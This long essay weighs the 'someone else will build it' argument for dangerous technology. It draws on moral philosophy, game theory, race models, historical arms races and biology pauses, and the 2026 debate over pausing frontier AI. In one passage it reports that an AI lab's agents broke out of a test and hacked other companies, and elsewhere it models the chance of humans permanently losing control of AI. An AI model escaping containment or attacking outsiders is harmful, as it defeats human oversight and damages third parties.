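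Critics reply that George would be putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams answered that this charge of squeamishness cannot settle the matter, because it works only if George treats his reluctance as a mere feeling. George sees it as a sign that accepting the job would be wrong, and the critics still have to show that he is mistaken.

George's case supports most real builders less than it seems to, because the older chemist's best point is that George would do the work slowly. A company that says someone else will build the technology usually intends to build it quickly and well.

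The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a similar weapons scientist in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He was much more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their consequences, but thought people who used this excuse overlooked many of them. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, which the next applicant might never have done. Refusing on moral grounds also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas rejected applicants would only complain about the shortage of jobs. And a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard not to do the same outside the laboratory.

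Williams thought that such side effects made no difference in George's case, partly because George was too obscure to set an example. Glover accepted that they would not always be enough to justify refusing. If an unknown scientist has a large family and no other prospects, the consequences may favour taking the job. But someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great effect by refusing. The head of a large AI company is more like Russell than like George in this respect, so the excuse that someone else will build it anyway is weakest for the people with the most influence.

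### Acts that matter only together

Glover also considered harms so small that nobody notices them. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has now made a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, so if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm.

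Glover did not apply this reasoning to cases with a sharp threshold. In an election, an extra vote for a candidate who already has enough votes to win does not change who wins. Whether a technology exists is more like an election, because it already exists when a second company builds it. But how soon it arrives, how widely people use it and how hard its builders compete are matters of degree. Glover's reasoning about the bandits therefore applies to a company that adds 1 per cent to the pace of a race.

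Derek Parfit considered cases with a threshold in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman affected whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. When any one of five companies could build a technology alone, that group is all five.

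Parfit still thought replaceability could matter, however. In another of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Someone who could be the fourth can instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth volunteer is ready to take the empty place. Parfit thought this person should save the ten. Staying to claim a quarter of the credit for saving the miners would leave the ten to die. By the same reasoning, a replaceable weapons scientist should find work that nobody else would do.

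Parfit's principle explains why all five companies would be doing wrong, but it does not show that one company would achieve anything by refusing while the other four carried on. Glover warned against the simple rule of acting as you would want everyone to act, because a state that followed it by disarming while its rivals stayed armed might be destroyed. So what a builder should do depends partly on what would make the others stop too.

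### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two standard games describe builders who would all do better by holding back together than by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each builder prefers to build regardless of what the other does, while in a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The table shows how one of two builders might value the four possible outcomes (higher is better).

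| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This one builds, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| This one holds back, the other builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who builds gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. A promise to hold back does not help, because each player gains by breaking it. The players need something that changes the payoffs, such as somebody to punish cheating.

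In the stag hunt, trust can be enough for both builders to hold back. If a builder thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, on average. Building is worth 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is more than one half. Two builders who each think the other will probably build will both build, although both would have preferred that neither did.

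A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ in what a company would do if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. A company that would rush to take the lead is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that would be relieved and stop too is in a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the first term because AI may be safer if everyone slows down, while a laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. That is true of both games, since holding back alone is worth 1 in each, so it doesn't show which one the labs are in.

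The answer depends on how dangerous the company thinks the technology is. Suppose that building alone is worth 10 if it goes well and −20 if it ends in disaster, and that mutual restraint is worth 6. Building alone is then worth 10 − 30*c* on average, where *c* is the chance of disaster. This is less than 6 once *c* exceeds about 13 per cent. Evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided both builders believe it and would suffer from the disaster themselves. If only one believes it, that builder cannot safely hold back, because the other still prefers to build alone.

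### How an extra builder changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. That level is the chance that its AI will be safe, but caution also slows the team down. The team with the highest capability minus caution finishes first. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

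Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing caution just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore lets the leader win only if

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's level of caution can't exceed its lead, so a lead of 0.2 gives a 20 per cent chance of safety. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead gives a 40 per cent chance, and if it falls to 0.2 or less, the leader can be fully cautious.

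Adding teams usually shrinks the best team's lead over the next. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, that lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With complete enmity between teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information about capabilities also increases the danger. Under the same assumptions, if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a caution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 67 per cent. A team that knows exactly how close its rival is has to cut its caution to match.

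So the second premise can be false even when the first is certain. Somebody else would have built the technology anyway, but adding a competitor makes everybody less careful. The model is very simple, though. Its teams cannot agree to stop or stay out of the race, and none is better than the others at making AI safe. Also, an extra team far ahead of the rest would lower the risk, because it could be cautious and still win.

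### Races against nobody

Builders can be wrong about whether anyone else is racing. In *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, describes two cases in which Americans raced against rivals who were far behind.

The first is the atomic bomb. The American fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission, but in 1942 the German army gave up on building one in time for the war. Late in 1944, an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The American programme also gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to start a large one of its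 own.

The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who shared the belief, later recalled that the head of Strategic Air Command had put the Soviet total at about a thousand. In September 1961 new intelligence, mostly from satellites, showed that it was four. The United States had about forty. The mistaken belief still helped to cause an arms race, in which the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles and the Soviet Union built enough to catch up.

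In both cases, the first premise was false or greatly exaggerated, and people acted on it before checking it, which secrecy made difficult. Because the rivals were not close, accurate knowledge would have removed much of the reason to hurry, although in the race model such knowledge makes a race between close rivals more dangerous.

AI companies today are competing with real rivals, but the two cases suggest that the belief that someone else will build it anyway may have helped start the race. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk now thinks that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, accelerated a race he had hoped to slow down. Musk had sued OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. Google would have kept developing AI anyway, but it might have faced less pressure to hurry.

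### The careful builder

The best defence of building a dangerous technology is that, if somebody is going to build it anyway, a more careful builder may make it less dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how its builders train it, test it and guard against misuse, and that a company which does these things well can reduce the risk from the whole industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

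Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this defence in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when the careful company develops powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent when anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone looks like a bad choice for the careful company.

How much taking part helps depends on what else it changes. If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, its presence raises the overall chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. But if its presence also makes every company hurry, and this lowers each one's chance of success by ten percentage points, the overall chance falls back to 60 per cent. If its example instead raises its rivals' chances by five points, the overall chance rises to 72.5 per cent.

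Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate. Nobody has measured the two effects against each other. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but his company profits from it.

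Every new competitor can also make the same argument. OpenAI's founders thought they would be a better alternative to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative. All of these companies add to the competition, but at most one can be the most careful. A builder that relies on this defence should therefore be able to say what it does differently and let outsiders check.

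The comparison of 80 with 60 per cent also leaves out the possibility that everyone slows down. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make AI safer. If he is right, the careful builder's defence justifies taking part only while a coordinated slowdown is out of reach, and it gives the builder a reason to work towards one.

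### Stopping alone and stopping together in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz gives the text and counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

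Early counts found that about one in ten of Anthropic's employees had signed, one in thirty of OpenAI's and one in fifty of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leo Gao, who also works at OpenAI, wrote that since nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". This is how someone in a stag hunt would reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the petition understated the danger. He argued that if bridge engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

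Governments were less willing to slow down. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who values winning that highly is in a prisoner's dilemma and would not stop just because the other side did.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September appeals by Amodei and other executives to slow down as "fearmongering". It was not responding to the employees' petition. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and his plan asked the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Officials in Beijing might understandably see this as an attempt to stay ahead. Each side in a stag hunt has to believe that the other will hold back, and a proposal also meant to preserve one side's lead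 makes that harder to believe.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

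In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of waiting (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay, which partly explains the low figure. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve AI. Lifland considers this more important if it lasts. In the group's model, keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

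In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligent AI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions. They are also an imperfect test of acting alone, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model and kept working on the rest. A company that stopped all its research might delay dangerous capabilities by more, or might lose its place to a rival. The estimate of two to three days also excludes any effect on other companies' behaviour and any benefit from better security.

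The delay shows that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks without a law or an agreement forcing it to. OpenAI had done something similar. After its AI agents broke out of a test in July and hacked other companies, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. The claim that no company can risk stopping alone is therefore too strong for short pauses, but it is much more plausible for long ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months.

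A builder who believes that someone else will build a technology anyway can still promise to stop if the others do, and help make such promises checkable. The petition asks for the means to do this. Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can verify what it does. Such verification could make rivals more willing to hold back too in a stag hunt, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival that knew Anthropic had stopped would still prefer to build.

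## Does restraint only delay, or can it become permanent?

Anthropic expected its training delay to end in January. Critics of longer pauses tend to predict either that the pause will collapse and somebody will build the technology anyway, or that nobody will ever lift it. A delay and a permanent refusal look the same while they last, but they differ in how likely restraint is to break down each year and whether that likelihood falls over time.

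### How long restraint lasts

The hazard rate is the chance per year that restraint breaks down, given that it has held so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance that restraint lasts *t* years is e^(−*ht*). At 5 per cent a year, the median delay is 14 years, and the chance of lasting a century is under 1 per cent. At any constant rate above zero, restraint is certain to fail eventually, so determinists would be right that it only delays a technology.

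Suppose the rate starts at 5 per cent but halves every twenty years. The rate added up over the whole future is 0.05 × 20 / ln 2, or about 1.44, so the chance that restraint never breaks down is e^(−1.44), or about 24 per cent. The table also shows a rate that starts at 1 per cent but doubles every twenty years.

| Chance that restraint lasts | Constant 5% | Starts at 5%, halves every 20 years | Starts at 1%, doubles every 20 years |
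|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 37% | 49% | 75% |
| 50 years | 8% | 30% | 26% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 25% | 0.01% |
| For ever | 0 | 24% | 0 |

In the last column, restraint looks safest for the first few decades but has almost no chance of lasting a century. Twenty years of successful restraint is therefore weak evidence that it will last another eighty.

To show that nobody can forgo a technology for good, determinists need the premise that the pressure to build it never fades, or fades slowly enough. Barnett and colleagues assume constant pressure when they compare humanity to a stream, because gravity never weakens. If the chance that restraint fails in year *t* is 1/(20 + *t*), it starts at 5 per cent and keeps falling, but restraint still fails eventually. Restraint then has a 17 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 2 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance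 of failure instead fell to 0.1 per cent and stayed there, the median wait from then on would be almost 700 years. Restraint would still only delay the technology, but few people alive today would care about the difference between a delay that long and a permanent halt.

Nuclear weapons offer a rough test of whether the rate falls. Of the 18 countries whose motivation McNamara's 1963 memorandum rated, three had built or tested a nuclear weapon by 1974, which is about 1.7 per cent per country per year. At that rate, about eight of the other fifteen would have done so by now, even allowing for the two that no longer exist, but none has.

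This is good evidence that the rate for the group fell, but it does not show that any one country became less likely to build. If the keenest countries build first, the reluctant ones remain, and the average rate falls even if no country has become more reluctant. This matters little for counting nuclear powers, but it matters a great deal if the goal is for a technology never to exist, because the outcome then depends on the keenest builder.

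### Why the pressure fades or grows

A substitute can reduce the pressure to build nuclear weapons, as American protection did for West Germany and Japan. The loss of skills can too, if designers retire without training successors. Norms can also become treaty obligations. Sweden studied an atomic bomb in the 1950s and 1960s but has since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a government that wanted one today would first have to break or leave the treaty.

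The people who would gain from the technology may also leave the field. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post by a group that researches the future of AI, notes that new technologies often depend on investors' hopes because they are not yet profitable. Even a temporary ban damages those hopes, since investors may reasonably doubt that it will end. Investment falls quickly, while the supply of skilled people shrinks more slowly, as students choose other careers, but also takes longer to rebuild. After a while, few people are left who would lobby to lift the ban.

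Other changes raise the rate. Inputs get cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so a measure that made computation ten times as expensive would lose its effect in about seven to ten years. As knowledge spreads, more people have to hold back. A new rival can also create a motive, as when Pakistan built nuclear weapons largely because India had tested one.

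A government can influence most of these forces, for example by paying for a substitute or controlling a scarce input. But it has to keep doing so, and if the input becomes cheap enough, controlling it may require far more intrusive policing than at the start.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists and governments have sometimes paused research intending to resume it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium common in both laboratories and human intestines, might acquire tumour genes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers to stop until an international conference had assessed the risks.

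The pause on recombinant DNA research was voluntary and much narrower than the ban on all such experiments that AI Impacts describes. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter calling for the pause asked scientists to halt two types of experiment: giving bacteria a kind of resistance they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. It advised researchers not to undertake lightly a third type, linking animal DNA to plasmids. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied.

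About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict guidelines. *Trust in Science*, which compares the episode with later debates about editing human genes, describes the result as a partial lifting of the ban.

In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. At the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. None of the proposed laws passed, but the NIH funded most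 of the research and could withhold its money.

The full halt lasted about seven months. The rules that followed applied to more kinds of work but prohibited less of it. The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal. The NIH then relaxed the rules, though AI Impacts says they remain stricter than before 1974. The pause was likely to end from the start, because the researchers who had stopped wanted to resume, and further work could show whether their concerns were justified.

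The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. This research gives viruses new abilities so that scientists can learn which mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt, which lasted a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. This halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

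The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for proposals of this kind. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

In both cases officials replaced the pause with a system of permission. People overlook this outcome when they ask only whether a pause will collapse or last forever. Experience with recombinant DNA eased most biologists' original worries, but nobody could be reassured in the same way about experiments meant to make a virus more dangerous, and the pressure for restraint came back.

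### The regulatory ratchet

Two examples are too few to establish how often pauses end, and a pause can also become permanent. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors. Those reactors never restarted, and the country closed its last three remaining reactors in April 2023.

AI Impacts explains such cases by a regulatory ratchet, in which governments find it easier to impose a rule than to remove one. Lawmakers are expected to respond to problems, and they gain little by repealing old rules. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists and can now defend the status quo. The ban has also left the opposing industry with less money and influence. If lawmakers do lift the ban, they often keep some of its restrictions, as the NIH did.

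The strength of the ratchet depends on what happens when lawmakers cannot agree. Suppose each new parliament has a 20 per cent chance of voting to keep a ban, a 20 per cent chance of voting to end it, and a 60 per cent chance of deadlock. If the ban stays in force until a parliament repeals it, it has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five parliaments (0.8^5). If it lapses unless each parliament renews it, the chance is 0.03 per cent (0.2^5), even though the voting odds are the same. AI Impacts says that laws with an expiry date could make the contest more even but are uncommon.

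American Prohibition is a counterexample to the idea that bans tend to become permanent. The ban on alcohol was part of the Constitution, which is very hard to amend, yet it lasted only from 1920 to 1933. AI Impacts allows for repeal when a ban's effects are so visibly bad that they provoke a reaction much stronger than the original movement, and Prohibition arguably fits. Drinkers also knew what they were missing. People who have never had a technology are less likely to be angry about its absence, so early bans are probably harder to reverse.

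The argument that bans last through inertia is plausible, but its examples are mostly ones people remember because the ban lasted. Nobody seems to have counted how many temporary bans on technologies governments extended and how many they let lapse. The argument also applies mainly within a country. A German ban on new reactors can stay in force through inertia for decades without making any other country less likely to build them.

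### Would a pause on AI ever end?

People disagree over whether a pause on advanced AI could become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people now alive, but it also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The last is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". If other research continued, such a ban would be a counterexample to Bostrom's own completion conjecture.

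Bostrom suggests two ways a delay could become permanent without anyone intending it. Governments could keep putting off the launch of a risky AI, much as a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may think "not yet" each time the moment comes. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy. It could be in their interest to wait a few decades for a safer AI, but by then a new group would be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

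How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company can slow down to take precautions only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last too long, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere. Competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement.

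wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, is more worried about money. This LessWrong essay, published on 30 November, argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward: steadily improving computer chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. Only the slow improvement of chips would be left.

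Investors can panic. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a market crash in November that wiped out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, and others said investors feared regulation. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks had already fallen before the vote, and they attribute the crash to doubts about revenue. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, an AI winter could come without any pause, and if a pause happened to come first, people would blame it for the winter.

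But wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent end. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $10 billion when the money runs out, and the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years. After 25 years the same training would cost about $10 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Chips might improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them. Even so, the pressure to train such a model would be growing again, and only continued enforcement could stop organisations from doing so.

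Katja Grace (2026), co-founder of AI Impacts, took the opposite view on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me*, arguing that an AI pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Grace compares people who fear a permanent pause to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Grace argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think, and asks why the present generation should make huge sacrifices to prevent later generations from making the decision.

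This is a good answer to the worry that society would lose interest. It is less effective against the ratchet, since people can remember a technology and still fail to repeal the law against it. However, to make a pause permanent, the ratchet has to hold for a very long time, through changes of government, economic crises and wars. If each generation looked at the evidence and decided again to wait, the present generation might disagree with those choices, but they would not be a mistake that nobody could correct.

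Those who want a pause can also design it to end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop training more capable models, and resume if others do not stop in response. Its researchers would move to alignment and products, so the company would keep its staff and income, which addresses much of wolajacy's worry. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

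### "It cannot be stopped" and "it might never restart"

Opponents of a pause sometimes argue both that AI cannot be stopped, which requires the hazard rate to stay high, and that a pause might never end, which requires it to fall close to zero. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a given pause would collapse within ten years can give it at most a 10 per cent chance of lasting for ever, so the two objections cannot both be strong against the same pause.

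The objections that a pause in AI development would not last and that it might become permanent can be strong against different kinds of pause. A loose agreement among a few companies might collapse in months, while a global ban with inspectors in every large data centre might outlast its purpose. An opponent could therefore reasonably say that weak pauses are useless and strong ones dangerous. But an opponent who says this has conceded that a strong pause can work, and the remaining question is whether there is something in between, such as a ban that expires unless governments renew it.

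Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing and disease may oppose a pause if there is even a small chance that it becomes permanent. This reason is coherent, but its strength depends on how large the benefits would be and how dangerous it would be to continue. Anyone who gives it cannot also claim that somebody will certainly build the technology anyway.

A pause could also last indefinitely in the countries that adopt it and never begin in others, as when Germany gave up nuclear power while China kept building reactors. If this happened with AI, both predictions would come true, but AI would still get built, and the people who had paused would have lost their influence over how it was done.

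## If restraint only delays, what is the delay worth?

Delaying a technology that will come anyway is still worth something if conditions improve in the meantime, but it does harm if other dangers build up or people go without the technology's benefits. So people who agree that restraint can only delay a technology may still disagree about whether to delay it by a month, by fifty years or not at all.

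### What can improve while people wait

During a delay, researchers can learn how to make the technology safer. Others can build defences against it, such as vaccines against an engineered virus. Governments can pass laws and train inspectors, and everyone can learn more about how dangerous the technology is. None of this happens just because time passes. If a company used a six-week delay like Anthropic's to plan a larger model, it would gain little safety.

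Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that the value of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, AI improves rapidly for 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Gan supposes that pausing for a year at the start, while safety research continues, would cut this risk to 40 per cent. This requires each month of research to remove about 8 per cent of all later danger. By Gan's formula, if research were half as productive, the pause would cut the risk only to about 57 per cent. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 76 per cent, because people would be exposed to the existing models for an extra year.

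A government therefore cannot know in advance how long a delay it needs. Suppose it promises to keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. With the limit Gan uses, it will have to break one promise if safety research turns out less than 57 per cent as productive as in the example.

It also matters which technologies people delay. Bostrom has long recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can be worthwhile even if people eventually obtain both. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen. Without the defence, the weapon has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, so the chance of a disaster during the five-year gap is about 10 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years, or getting the defence three years sooner,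 reduces it to about 4 per cent. Delaying both by three years doesn't reduce it, because the gap is still five years.

Differential development is hard to apply when the same research can both protect and harm. Gain-of-function research, for example, may help people design both vaccines and weapons. In AI, Gan notes, regulators can detect large amounts of computing power but have more trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable.

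### Keeping the choice open

People often cannot take back a dangerous technology once they launch it, but they can usually still launch it later if they wait. If they expect to learn something important in the meantime, waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of choosing after the evidence arrives.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or very dangerous, with a 60 per cent chance. Success is worth 100, disaster is worth −100, and never launching is worth 0. Launching is worth 96 on average if the technology is fairly safe and −20 if it is dangerous, so launching today is worth 38. A year of testing would reveal which kind it is, but benefits worth 5 would be lost in the meantime. A government that launches only if the technology proves fairly safe gets 96 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 43 after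 subtracting the lost benefits. But a government that will launch whatever the test results gets only 33, so it would do better not to wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a developer who tests an AI each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The developer does best by launching early if the AI keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing postponed the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduced the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, testing brought the launch forward by about two years, and the benefits of launching sooner outweighed the slight increase in average risk at launch.

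Waiting can also close off options, since somebody who dies this year cannot use next year's cure.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Background risk is the danger that accumulates for as long as one waits. Transition risk is the danger that people run once, when they introduce the technology. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a minimal model, published in 2021, for weighing one against the other. In this model, a successful launch makes the world safe, a failed launch destroys it, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of success. The rule for when to launch follows in four steps:

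1. If the background risk is *m* a year, the chance that the world survives a wait of *t* years is e^(−*mt*).
2. If safety work reduces the transition risk at a rate of *s* a year from a starting value of *P*₀, the transition risk after *t* years is *P* = *P*₀ × e^(−*st*).
3. The overall chance of success is therefore e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).
4. While the world survives, a little more waiting raises the chance of success by *sP* a year and lowers it by *m*(1 − *P*) a year. Waiting pays as long as the first is larger, which is true until *P* falls to *m*/(*m* + *s*).

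The table applies this rule to a technology whose transition risk starts at 20 per cent, so launching at once has an 80 per cent chance of success.

| Background risk per year | Rate of safety progress per year | Launch when transition risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 11% | 3 years | 83% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 33% | None | 80% |

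In the last row the technology is already below the threshold, so people should launch it immediately, even though safety work could still make it much safer.

If background risk means only the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, it may be lower than any figure in the table. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent in natural risk. It also cites an estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. These figures make a long wait look very attractive, but they leave out engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which could raise the background risk during the wait.

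A government that cares mainly about its own survival will use a higher background risk when deciding whether to launch than one that cares about all of humanity. If safety improves at 10 per cent a year, a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly danger to itself will launch when the transition risk is about 9 per cent. Humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, would be better off if the government waited until the transition risk was 1 per cent. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if it made the technology just safe enough for a selfish government to launch.

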